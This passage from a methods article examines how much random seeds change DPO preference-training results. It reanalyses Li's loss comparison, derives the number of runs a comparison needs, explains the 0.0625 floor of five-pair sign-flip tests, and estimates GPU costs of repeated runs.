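| DPO | 51.18 | 49.08 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 2.27 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 38.67 | 1.78 | 2.18 | 2.12 |

Li used $K-1$ for one other method in the same comparison, a reinforcement learning algorithm called SGRPO, and reported a spread of 0.57. The 0.59 reported for supervised fine-tuning becomes 0.72 when calculated with $K-1$, so the two reported figures are not directly comparable. The five-seed figures also appear to use $K-1$, because they reproduce the published p-values only if they do.

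The ranking of the five methods stayed the same, as Li points out, but the gaps between them changed. DPO's score fell by 2.1 points and SimPO's by 4.8. All five methods scored higher before the fix than their averages after it. The order produced by seed 0 may have happened to suit every method, or something else may have changed when Li fixed the program.

IPO's scores varied least of the five methods in the reruns, and their spread was also small in the larger experiment. IPO's loss may help explain this, though Li did not test the explanation. DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred answer gains on the other, while IPO's loss is the squared distance between that gain and a fixed target, so overshooting the target raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. A method with a fixed target might depend less on which pairs come last.

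### What the two sets of runs leave unexplained

DPO's standard deviation is 2.27 points across five runs in the experiment with 20 losses and 0.61 across the three reruns, or 0.75 with the usual formula. Both experiments used the same model, loss and test, and the threefold difference could be chance. If the true spread is the same, estimates from five runs and three runs will still differ by at least a factor of three about 13% of the time. The 95% intervals for the true spread overlap widely, at 1.4 to 6.5 points from the five runs and 0.4 to 4.7 from the three. Pooling the two sets gives an estimate of 1.9 points.

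The training losses are harder to explain. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants finished with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler fault. Identical training should produce identical models, and identical models should get the same score when they always take the most likely word. Yet the smallest standard deviation among the 20 variants is 0.60 points, or about eight problems. Li does not identify the 12 variants, but even if they were the 12 with the smallest standard deviations, one of them would have a standard deviation of 2.41 points.

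Rounding differences during evaluation can change individual answers, but they are unlikely to produce a spread of 2.41 points. If answers changed independently of one another, the standard deviation on 1,319 problems could not exceed 1.38 points, even if every answer had a 50% chance of being correct. The larger spread suggests that something changed many answers together. The prompts might have differed, because Li showed the model eight worked examples before each problem and a different choice of examples could raise or lower the whole score. Or the models might have differed after all, for instance if the recorded losses and the scores came from different sets of runs.

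SimPO's average supports the second explanation. Before the fix, SimPO scored 43.44% with every seed. If the same fault had affected its five runs in the larger experiment, they should also have scored about 43.44%. Their average was 38.23%, close to the 38.67% of the reruns. So at least some runs in the larger experiment seem to have had working seeds. Li says the raw evaluation outputs are public, so another researcher may be able to settle the question.

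The claim that no variant beats DPO depends on the larger spread. If DPO's true standard deviation were 0.75 points and the averages stayed the same, ORPO's lead of 4.12 points would be more than nine standard errors and would easily pass the corrected threshold. In the reruns, IPO leads DPO by 3.2 points, and Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.061 in the larger experiment. The two results may share seeds, so they may not be independent, but together they make it doubtful that IPO and DPO are equally good on this test.

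### What a seed changed in other studies

A seed can control only the order of the pairs, or every step from generating the answers to training the final model. Two studies that report results over several seeds may therefore have measured different sources of variation.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a short text from the internal activations that a language model produces when reading it. They used supervised training first, then DPO. For DPO, the model generated eight reconstructions of each text, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Using only the reconstruction, another language model answered questions about either the gist of the text or a detail, and a judge scored the answers against the original.

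Across five seeds, DPO raised the gist score by an average of 8.9 points out of 100 and the detail score by 7.0. The gains had standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.9 points, which give t-intervals of 8.9 ± 1.2 and 7.0 ± 1.1, so there is little doubt that DPO helps on this task.

Zhao and colleagues calculated each gain by subtracting the supervised model's score from that of the DPO model with the same seed. The supervised scores also varied between seeds, so the seed seems to have affected the first, supervised stage of training, in which an adapter starts from random values. Each supervised model would then have generated its own reconstructions, and each DPO run would have had its own preference pairs. If so, these repetitions include some variation in the preference data, which Li's do not.

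The gains had a small spread, but the DPO scores themselves may have varied more, because pairing by seed removes any variation that the two scores share. If the two scores had equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8, a standard deviation of 1.0 for the gain would correspond to 1.6 for each score. The gains were also less consistent on individual kinds of text. Wikipedia passages had the smallest average gain and the most variation between seeds relative to that gain.

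These figures help interpret the study's other results, most of which come from one seed. Zhao and colleagues compared several formulas for choosing the better reconstruction and trained one model with each. Three formulas that mixed different criteria gave gist scores of 33.4, 34.1 and 34.4. If scores from unrelated runs have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so these three scores are too close to rank the formulas. A formula that used only the gist criterion scored 36.3. This is a clearer lead, but even over the lowest of the three it is only about two standard deviations.

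*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two seeds would have led to different conclusions. In its test, a model sees images from inside a physical apparatus and must identify which controls somebody operated outside it. Each question covers one to six operations, and an answer counts as correct only if every operation is right. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B supervised training, then trained it further with DPO, SimPO or KTO.

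KTO's scores from two seeds were:

| | First seed | Second seed | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with four operations | 35.0 | 41.5 | 35.0 |
| All questions | 47.8 | 50.3 | 43.7 |

On questions with four operations, KTO would appear to add nothing with the first seed alone and 6.5 points with the second alone. Over all the questions, the two runs differ by only 2.5 points, and both improve on the supervised model.

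Part of the reason is that only 200 questions have four operations, so the gap of 6.5 points is a difference of 13 correct answers. If two models were equally good overall but disagreed on 30% of these questions, those disagreements alone would give the gap between their scores a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Averaging over all 1,180 questions lets many of the disagreements cancel.

The two seeds changed less of the process than in the activation study. All the preference runs started from the same supervised adapter, so the seed did not affect the supervised training or the adapter's starting values. It could change only the order of the examples and any random steps within preference training. Small differences in training could also affect which saved version of the model Lin and colleagues selected, since they chose it by its results on 100 validation episodes.

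The reported DPO score is 56.5% over all questions, compared with an average of 57.2% over two seeds for SimPO. The DPO scores probably come from one run, because the score for each question length corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. If the scores were averages of two runs, that would happen only about once in 64 times. The 0.7-point gap between DPO and SimPO is much smaller than the gap between the two KTO runs, so it is weak evidence that SimPO is better.

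Other DPO methods have more random steps for a seed to control. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) reports results over three seeds for a method that teaches a model to choose a strategy for each problem. A model writes solutions to 450 problems using eight strategies each, a judge model grades them, and the first model tries to repair the weak ones. Mohsin and colleagues build 5,830 preference pairs from the results and train in two phases, one for choosing a strategy and one for carrying it out. Repeating the whole process would probably give a larger spread in scores than changing only the training seed, which would leave the solutions, grades and pairs the same.

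Their graph of win rates during training has error bars that combine variation between evaluation batches with variation between runs. Readers can't separate the two, so they can't tell from the bars how much the result would change if somebody trained the model again.

The distinction matters even more for *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025), in which a second network, the scheduler, selects which preference pairs in each batch the language model trains on. Its selections depend on the language model's internal state, and the scheduler is itself trained on how the loss changes. A slightly different start can therefore lead to different selections, which change the model and so influence later selections. The paper refers to ten seeds, an unusually large number for DPO research, but these would capture the feedback only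 if each seed was a new training run rather than another evaluation of the same trained model.

Supervised fine-tuning scores can vary between runs as much as preference training scores, or more. In a study of supervised fine-tuning for Greek, three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, almost all of it due to the second run. An experimenter who had run only the first and third seeds would have seen a difference of 0.2 points and concluded that the seed hardly mattered. Two runs can therefore badly understate the spread when most runs agree and an occasional one fails, although these results do not measure the spread for DPO itself.

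### Evaluation noise mistaken for a seed effect

When experimenters score each trained model only once, evaluation noise adds to the spread between seeds and can look like an effect of training. A 2026 experiment tested this by evaluating one trained checkpoint repeatedly, which reproduced about 81% of an apparent seed effect. If that figure refers to the standard deviation, training accounts for about 59% of the apparent standard deviation, because variances add and √(1 − 0.81²) ≈ 0.59. If it refers to the variance, training accounts for about 44% of the standard deviation, because √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44. Evaluation noise makes up about 66% of the variance in the first case and 81% in the second.

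An experimenter can separate the two sources by scoring each trained model several times and subtracting the variance among one model's repeated scores from the variance across models. The correction can be large for win rates. Lambert reported a standard deviation of 1.24 points across repeated evaluations on AlpacaEval. If five DPO models, each evaluated once, had win rates with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, training would account for √(1.5² − 1.24²), or only 0.8 points. This estimate is rough with five models, because a small error in the 1.5 would change the result considerably.

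In Li's evaluations the model always picks the most likely next word, which avoids most of this problem. So the 81% figure doesn't imply that four fifths of the spread in Li's reruns is noise. The figure is more relevant to studies that sample their answers, use a language model as judge, or have small test sets.

### What governs the spread

The spread depends first on which random choices the experimenter redraws between runs. In Li's runs, each pass through the data covered 400 small batches. Even with eight examples per batch, that would be 3,200 examples, fewer than GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. A new shuffle may therefore have changed which preference pairs the model saw as well as their order, so part of what Li measured as a seed effect could be the effect of a different sample of pairs.

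How much scores vary between runs also depends on the test. In Li's experiments, DPO raised the score on GSM8K, the source of the training problems, by about 18 points, which left a lot of room for runs to differ in how much they improved. Five methods applied to the same 1.5-billion-weight model differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on MATH, a harder mathematics test. The trained models differed by 0.47 on an average of three tests of general reasoning. If replacing the whole training method changes a score by half a point, a new seed will probably not change it much more. This is an inference, because Li did not report repeated runs on those tests.

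Some scores can also change suddenly because of the answer format. Under Li's main measure, an answer counts only if it is in the expected form. One DPO run on a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% by this measure and 42.9% when other forms were allowed. Two models that are equally good at mathematics can have very different scores if only one has learned the format. Reporting both measures for every run would show whether the seed affected the reasoning or only the format.

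Two runs of the same method get different questions right, so the size of the test limits how small the spread in their scores can be. If two models disagree on 15% of GSM8K's test problems, that alone gives single runs a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, the same as in Li's DPO reruns. Those reruns are therefore consistent with models that are equally good overall but solve different problems. A standard deviation of 2.27 points would require some runs to be better than others across the whole test.

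Scores may also vary more between runs when the training set is small, as they did in the BERT experiments by Dodge and colleagues, but none of the DPO studies here repeated runs with different numbers of preference pairs.

There is almost no direct evidence for large models. The repeated DPO runs with working seeds come from models with 1.5 to 4 billion weights, and the KTO runs on a 9-billion-weight model had only two seeds. The scores from Li's two DPO runs at 3 billion weights were further apart than those from the three at 1.5 billion, but these are too few runs to establish a trend with size. Most of these experiments also used checkable answers or questions about a known text, whereas developers of large assistants often care about win rates on open-ended requests.

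For a model with 70 billion weights, the standard deviation of DPO scores between runs could plausibly be 0.5 points or 3 points. Estimating the average score with the same precision would take 36 times as many runs at 3 points as at 0.5.

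## How many runs a comparison needs

If scores vary by 2 points between runs, an experimenter can still detect a 1-point difference between two methods by training each one enough times. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected, the standard deviation between runs, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the desired statistical power. The reasoning is the same as for the number of test prompts.

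### The sample-size formula

Suppose an experimenter trains each of two methods $n$ times, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each method's average score then has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the experimenter reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction.

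If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would exceed that threshold only half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the true difference $\Delta$ equal to the sum and solving for $n$ gives the number of runs per arm:

$$n = 2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

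Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. This makes $n$ equal to $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ for 80% power and $21.0\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ for 90%. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. An experimenter who estimates it from the same runs must use a t-test, which has a higher threshold when there are few runs. The table gives the runs needed per arm, rounded up:

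| True difference | 80% power, formula | 80% power, t-test | 90% power, formula | 90% power, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 $\sigma$ | 63 | 64 | 85 | 86 |
| 1 $\sigma$ | 16 | 17 | 22 | 23 |
| 2 $\sigma$ | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 $\sigma$ | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The t-test adds about one run per arm before rounding. That hardly matters for small differences, but it can double the number of runs needed for large ones. Two entries were almost one run lower, because five runs detect a difference of 2$\sigma$ with 79% power and three runs detect 3$\sigma$ with 78%.

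Giving both methods the same seeds multiplies the number of runs the formula gives by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. A correlation of 0.5 would halve that number, but experimenters rarely know the correlation in advance.

In the Greek study described earlier, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) calculated how many runs they would need to confirm the effects of their changes to the data and training. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points and 90% power, their largest effect, 6.3 points, needs 21.0 × (4.4/6.3)² = 10.2, or 11 runs per arm. An effect of 3.2 points needs 21.0 × (4.4/3.2)² = 39.7, or 40 runs per arm. The t-test would raise these to 12 and 41. They couldn't afford either number, and they concluded that single-run differences in accuracy at this scale are noise.

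They separated one effect from the noise without repeating any single configuration many times. They trained 15 models that differed in several ways, and a second phase of training, which mixed in answers without written reasoning, changed accuracy by 6.9 points. Because the comparison used all 15 models, a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0008. Different configurations can therefore serve as repetitions for a factor they share, provided their other differences aren't correlated with that factor.

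### An uncertain standard deviation

The formula needs $\sigma$, which usually comes from a small pilot experiment. If scores are normally distributed, the chi-square distribution gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation. Since the required number of runs depends on its square, the uncertainty in that number is much greater:

| Pilot runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Required runs, as a multiple of the estimate |
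|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.58 to 2.1 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated their standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, so its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Across that interval, the formula gives between 3 and about 400 runs to detect their 6.3-point effect.

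Small pilots also tend to underestimate the standard deviation, which leads experimenters to plan too few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* gives an example in which a pilot of five runs estimates a standard deviation of 0.6 when the true value is 1. To detect a difference of 0.9 with 80% power in a one-sided test, the experimenter would choose 7 runs per arm instead of the 17 required, and the power would be about 48%. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs per method, and then more runs than the calculation gives.

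Twenty pilot runs would take more compute than most published DPO comparisons. Pooling the spread over several methods would take less. If all 20 of Li's losses had the same spread between runs, five runs of each would give an interval of only 0.87 to 1.18 times the pooled estimate. Li's figures cast some doubt on that assumption, so the pooled estimate is better suited to planning than to the final test.

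Using a standard deviation from another setting is riskier. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated the spread of several fairness measures from six training runs of a speech model. For one measure, the number of seeds needed to detect a given difference fell from five to one when the experiment used 960 hours of speech instead of 460. Another measure needed an estimated 94 seeds. Estimates from six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude, so the paper interprets this figure as meaning more runs than anyone will train.

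### Testing many methods at once

The five-run comparison in *How Many Random Seeds?* described earlier had a p-value of 0.031, but it was a false alarm, since both sets of runs used the same algorithm. The 5% rate of false alarms applies to each comparison, so somebody who makes 19 independent comparisons among equally good methods has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm, since $1-0.95^{19}$ is 0.62.

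The Bonferroni correction that Li used keeps this chance below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes detects more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It doesn't change Li's results, because ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is well above the second threshold of 0.0028.

The correction depends on which tests the experimenter groups together. Mao and colleagues trained one model 32 times with random rewards on ordinary arithmetic questions. Accuracy rose in 6 runs, fell in 25 and stayed the same in one. Without correction, the p-value for the hypothesis that rises and falls are equally likely is 0.0009. After Holm's correction over the 150 tests of this kind in their study, it is 0.13. Experimenters should choose the group of tests before seeing the results, because choosing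 it afterwards could let them make almost any such finding significant or not.

Li's 19 comparisons also share the same five DPO runs. If those runs were unusually poor, every variant would look better than it is. Extra DPO runs would reduce this shared error. When $k$ methods are compared with one baseline and the total number of runs is fixed, a standard rule is to give the baseline about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many runs as each method. Li's 100 runs could have been 24 of DPO and 4 of each variant. If results vary equally between runs for every loss, this would reduce the standard error of each comparison by about 15%.

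### The power of Li's experiment

Li states that five seeds per loss give 80% power to detect effects of at least 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. But for an effect of that size, the formula gives 15.7/0.8² = 24.5 runs per arm, and the t-test needs 26. Five runs give only about 20% power.

One point equals 0.8 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is 1.25 points. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points, so 1 point is only 0.44 standard deviations, and the power drops to about 9%.

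The smallest true differences that five runs per arm detect with 80% power are:

| Threshold for the p-value | In standard deviations | In points, at a spread of 2.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (uncorrected) | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.0026 (corrected for 19 comparisons) | 3.4 | 7.7 |

No variant's average beat DPO's by more than 4.12 points. If ORPO's true lead were 4.12 points and both losses had a spread of 2.27, the corrected test would detect it only about 19% of the time. To detect a 1-point lead with 80% power, Li would have needed about 82 runs of each loss without the correction. With it, Li would have needed about 155 runs of each, or 3,100 in total.

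These figures depend on the spread, which remains uncertain after Li's two experiments. If the spread were 0.75 points, as in the DPO reruns, the detectable differences would shrink to 1.5 and 2.6 points. Even then, the experiment would be unlikely to detect a 1-point improvement.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With five runs per arm, an observed lead must be at least 1.46 estimated standard deviations to pass the uncorrected threshold. If the true lead is 0.8 standard deviations, a significant result will usually overstate it greatly. A reader who sees only the significant results from several small experiments will think the methods differ more than they do.

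### Why "no significant winner" does not mean "equal"

A p-value above the threshold means that run-to-run variation could plausibly explain the observed difference, not that the true difference is zero or small. Li's version of DPO with a hinge loss scored 0.11 points above ordinary DPO, with a p-value of 0.94. This is the closest result in the study, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to 3.5 points. The hinge loss could therefore be 3 points better, which many researchers would call a clear improvement.

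To show that two methods are practically equal, an experimenter first chooses the largest difference that doesn't matter, then checks that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply this reasoning to a small DPO pilot with three paired seeds. Their interval was −0.023 to 0.069, and they note that ruling out an important benefit would require an interval inside the margin.

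The usual equivalence test requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie within the margin. For two equally good methods with a spread of 2.27 points and a margin of 1 point, reaching 80% power takes about 90 runs per arm. Showing that two losses are within a point of each other therefore takes about as many runs as detecting a 1-point difference between them.

Li's figures also suggest that the losses are not all equally good. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, which had the two lowest averages, the averages of the other 18 losses have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those losses were equally good, run-to-run variation would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. An analysis of variance, which checks whether several averages differ more than chance would allow, gives a p-value far below 0.001. This is evidence that some of these losses are better than others on this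 test, but it doesn't identify one that beats DPO, which ranks in the middle. This result also depends on the published spreads being right.

### Five paired seeds and the limit of 0.0625

The choice of test can prevent a significant result however large the effect is. Suppose an experimenter trains two methods with the same five seeds and calculates the five differences in score. A sign-flip test avoids the t-test's assumption that these differences are normally distributed. It assumes only that, if the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The steps are:

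1. Calculate the average of the five differences.
2. Recalculate it for every possible assignment of plus and minus signs to the differences. There are 2⁵, or 32, assignments.
3. Count how many averages are at least as far from zero as the original, in either direction, and divide by 32.

A two-sided sign-flip test on five paired seeds has 32 possible sign assignments. The original signs and their complete reversal give averages equally far from zero, so both count towards the p-value. Even if one method wins with every seed, the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625.

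*Multiple testing* (2026) traces the test to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of paired maize plants. Darwin had 15 pairs, which give 32,768 assignments, so the limit didn't matter. With $F$ pairs, as *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) shows, the lowest possible p-value is $2/2^F$:

| Pairs | Lowest two-sided p-value |
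|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 0.0020 |

An experimenter needs at least six pairs for a p-value below 0.05 to be possible, and at least ten for one below Li's corrected threshold of 0.0026. Good power usually requires more pairs.

Mao and colleagues trained three versions of a model five times each, with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy rose in all 15 runs, and the average gains for the three versions were 63, 83 and 85 points. A sign test, which uses only the directions of the changes, gave a p-value of 0.0625 for each version, the lowest it can give with five runs. The gains are clearly real, and the p-values are this high only because each version had so few runs.

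*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) also reports a p-value of 0.0625 from five paired data splits, and explains that the analysis could not have reached 0.05. Without that explanation, a reader could easily think the result narrowly missed significance, when 0.0625 was the lowest p-value possible.

The limit can make a rule for claiming improvements impossible to satisfy. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends claiming a significant improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. The paper presents the test's conservatism with few seeds as an advantage. But with five seeds or fewer, the rule would reject almost every improvement, even one of 80 points.

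An experimenter with only five seeds has other options. A one-sided test can give a p-value as low as 1/32, or 0.031, but it is valid only if the experimenter chose the direction before seeing the scores. A permutation test that ignores the pairing can reassign the ten scores to the two methods in 252 ways, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. A paired t-test has no such limit because it also uses the sizes of the differences, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and five are too few to check that properly.

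### When two or three runs are enough

Many experimenters reply that they look only for effects large enough to show up in a few runs. The formula supports them when the effect really is large. With a t-test and 80% power, the smallest detectable differences are:

| Runs per arm | In standard deviations | In points, at a spread of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
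| 10 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The spread of 2.2 points is the median over Li's 20 losses. DPO raised the starting model's score by about 18 points in that experiment, so two or three runs would be plenty to show that DPO training helps on this test. Three runs of each method would almost always be enough to detect SimPO's 11.5-point deficit against DPO at the uncorrected threshold. Most differences between DPO variants are much smaller, and three runs per method are too few to establish them.

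Three runs per arm were enough in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025). The paper compared two ways of training a small language model with one seed, then repeated both with two more seeds. The averages differed by 7 to 12 times the run-to-run standard deviation on four measures, and Welch's t-test gave p-values of 0.003 to 0.008. Even these p-values would not meet Li's corrected threshold, because Welch's test has to estimate each arm's spread from only three scores.

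A comparison also needs fewer runs if $\sigma$ is reliably known from outside it. Two runs per arm can then detect a difference of 2.8 standard deviations with 80% power, instead of 5.7, and three runs can detect 2.3. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* applies the same idea to single runs, and treats a difference between two of them as larger than seed variation if it exceeds 2.77 standard deviations. That threshold would be 6.1 points for a spread of 2.2 points, and its accuracy depends on how well the spread is estimated.

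Two or three runs can also miss an occasional training failure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that about one in three runs of their configuration scores roughly 8 points low. If so, two runs would include no failure 44% of the time, and three runs 30% of the time. An experimenter who put the spread of runs without a failure into the formula would plan too few runs.

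## What repeated runs cost for large models

Ten DPO runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights can cost about $10 in rented computing time, while ten runs of a model with 70 billion can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The usual objection to repeating runs, that they cost too much, is therefore sound only for some experiments. A short calculation usually shows whether it applies to a given experiment.

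### The budget for a comparison

The cost of comparing several methods is

$$C = A\,K\,(c_{\text{train}} + c_{\text{eval}}) + C_{\text{search}}$$

where $A$ is the number of arms, $K$ is the number of runs per arm, and $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{eval}}$ are the costs of training and evaluating one model. $C_{\text{search}}$ is the cost of finding good settings for each method, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and $\beta$. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor used for one hour.

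If the experimenter tries $M$ settings in each of $A$ arms and trains a model fully for each setting, the search costs $A\,M\,(c_{\text{train}} + c_{\text{eval}})$. With eight settings and five repeated runs per arm, the search costs more than the repeats.

### The arithmetic of one run

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so reading a text costs about 2 operations per weight per token. DPO's cost has three parts:

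- The trained model reads the answer, which costs 2 operations per weight per token.
- The backward pass calculates how the loss changes with each weight, which costs about 4.
- The reference model reads the same answer, which costs 2.

Each run takes 8 operations per weight per token, over both answers in every pair. The reference model never changes, so the experimenter can calculate its probabilities once and store them, which leaves 6 operations per weight per token for each run.

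Suppose a laboratory trains all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model once through 300,000 preference pairs, with 600 tokens in each answer. Suppose also that each processor completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the maximum for an H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. Leaving out the prompts, the calculation is:

1. The answers contain 300,000 × 2 × 600 = 360 million tokens.
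2. Training takes 8 × 70 billion × 360 million = 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations.
3. Dividing by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 504,000 seconds, or 140 GPU-hours.

Two arms of five runs each take 1,400 GPU-hours, which costs $4,200 at the price Li uses, $3 per GPU-hour. Storing the reference probabilities would reduce the total to 1,085 GPU-hours, because the reference model would run only once, for 35 GPU-hours, and each training run would then take 105.

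Arms can differ in running time. SimPO has no reference model, so it should take about three quarters as long as DPO. In Li's experiments on a model with 1.5 billion weights, a SimPO run took 14 minutes and a DPO run 20, close to this ratio. But IPO took 26 minutes even though it needs the same arithmetic as DPO, so the formula is only a rough guide to running times.

### Why real runs cost more

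The calculation assumes that the model fits in memory. Full training with the common Adam optimiser usually stores 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam uses to set the size of each update

Training a model with 70 billion weights takes at least 1.12 terabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per weight. The reference model adds 0.14 terabytes unless its probabilities are already stored. Holding both for a single run takes at least 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more to hold the intermediate results of the calculation. A group with eight H100s can't make up for the missing memory by running longer, unless it moves part of the data to slower memory.

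Training with adapters takes less memory because only the small set of added weights has gradients and running averages. The frozen weights take 140 gigabytes and serve as the reference model when the adapter is switched off, so four H100s could be enough. The arithmetic falls to about 6 operations per weight per token because the backward pass no longer calculates gradients for the frozen weights.

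Memory limits can also depend on how an experimenter divides the hardware. Li used adapters for the 7-billion-weight models and says full training at that size was infeasible on the available hardware. By the count above, full training would need about 126 gigabytes, which is too much for one H100 but not for two. Li lists eight H100s and used software that can split a model among them, but ran each of these jobs on only one.

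Processors also spend time waiting for data or for one another, and real answers can be much longer than 600 tokens, so a run can take many more GPU-hours than the formula predicts. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs for models of several sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, using 258,622 preference pairs. At 14 billion weights, 17 combinations took 2,809 GPU-hours, an average of 165 per run. The formula gives 24 GPU-hours per run for answers of 600 tokens, about a seventh of that average.

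The length limit was 4,096 tokens for a prompt and answer together. If every text had reached the limit, the formula would give 165 GPU-hours, which matches the measured average. Many texts must have been shorter, so the processors probably ran well below 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Small models run even further below that speed because they leave more of each processor idle. At 0.6 billion weights, a run took 23 GPU-hours, while the formula gives about 1.

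If training a 70-billion-weight model were as inefficient as training the 14-billion-weight one, each run in the earlier example would take about 960 GPU-hours instead of 140. Ten runs would cost about $29,000. On 32 processors, each run would take 30 hours, so ten runs one after another would take nearly two weeks. A group that shares its processors with others might wait much longer.

Failed runs add to the cost. Mahadik and colleagues left crashed and cancelled jobs out of their totals, so their project used more computing time than they report. Other runs finish normally but are useless as repeats. At 7 billion weights, the seed fault described earlier made Li's second runs of DPO, SimPO and supervised fine-tuning give the same results as the first. Those three second runs took about 17 GPU-hours, or $50.

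The amount of computing also depends on how much of the training process each repetition includes. Mahadik and colleagues first trained every model with supervised learning, using about 30,400 updates compared with 2,031 for DPO. Each supervised update takes less computing than a DPO update because it involves one answer per example and no reference model. If the texts were equally long, the supervised stage would still take between five and six times as much computing as DPO, so repeating both stages would take more than six times as much as repeating DPO alone.

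### What published experiments spent

Li's entire study of about 240 training runs took around 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705. Training the 100 models in the comparison of 20 losses took 30 GPU-hours, or $90. Ten adapter runs at 7 billion weights took nearly twice as long as those 100 runs together.

Inefficient training seems to explain part of the long run time at 7 billion weights. A DPO run took 13 minutes at 3 billion weights but about 6 hours at 7 billion, which is 28 times as long for a model 2.3 times as large. Adapters don't explain the jump, because the adapter runs at 3 billion weights also took only 12 or 13 minutes. Even if every answer had filled the limit of 512 tokens, the formula gives less than 20 minutes for the 7-billion-weight run. Finding and fixing the cause of the slowdown could free enough computing time for many repeated runs.

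Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 GPU-hours, about 50 times as many as Li, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Training took 8,454 of those hours and evaluation took 3,395. At $3 per GPU-hour, the total cost is about $35,500.

These are the costs of single training runs and of ten runs, enough for five of each of two similar methods. The figures for Mahadik and colleagues are averages over their settings:

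| Model and data | GPU-hours per run | Cost of ten runs at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights (Li) | 0.33 | $10 |
| 7 billion, adapter (Li) | 6 | $180 |
| 14 billion, 60,000 pairs (Mahadik and colleagues) | 18 | $550 |
| 14 billion, 258,622 pairs (Mahadik and colleagues) | 165 | $5,000 |
| 70 billion, 300,000 pairs, idealised | 140 | $4,200 |
| 70 billion, 300,000 pairs, at the 14-billion-weight runs' efficiency | 960 | $29,000 |

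The two 14-billion-weight rows show how much the choice of dataset affects cost. The smaller dataset, UltraFeedback, has about a quarter as many pairs, and its runs used half the length limit. One run on the larger dataset therefore costs as much as nine on UltraFeedback. An experimenter who wants to compare loss functions and has no reason to use the larger dataset could use UltraFeedback and repeat every run several times for the same money.

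Evaluation took 29% of the computing time in the study by Mahadik and colleagues. At 0.6 billion weights, it took 410 GPU-hours, while training took 234. This was partly because they evaluated about eleven saved versions of each model on the larger dataset, using eleven benchmarks and two judges. At 14 billion weights, evaluation took about 36 GPU-hours per setting, or roughly 3 for each saved version. If evaluation time rises in proportion to model size, evaluating one finished 70-billion-weight model on the same benchmarks would take about 16 GPU-hours, which is small compared with the time needed to train it.

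### More seeds or more settings

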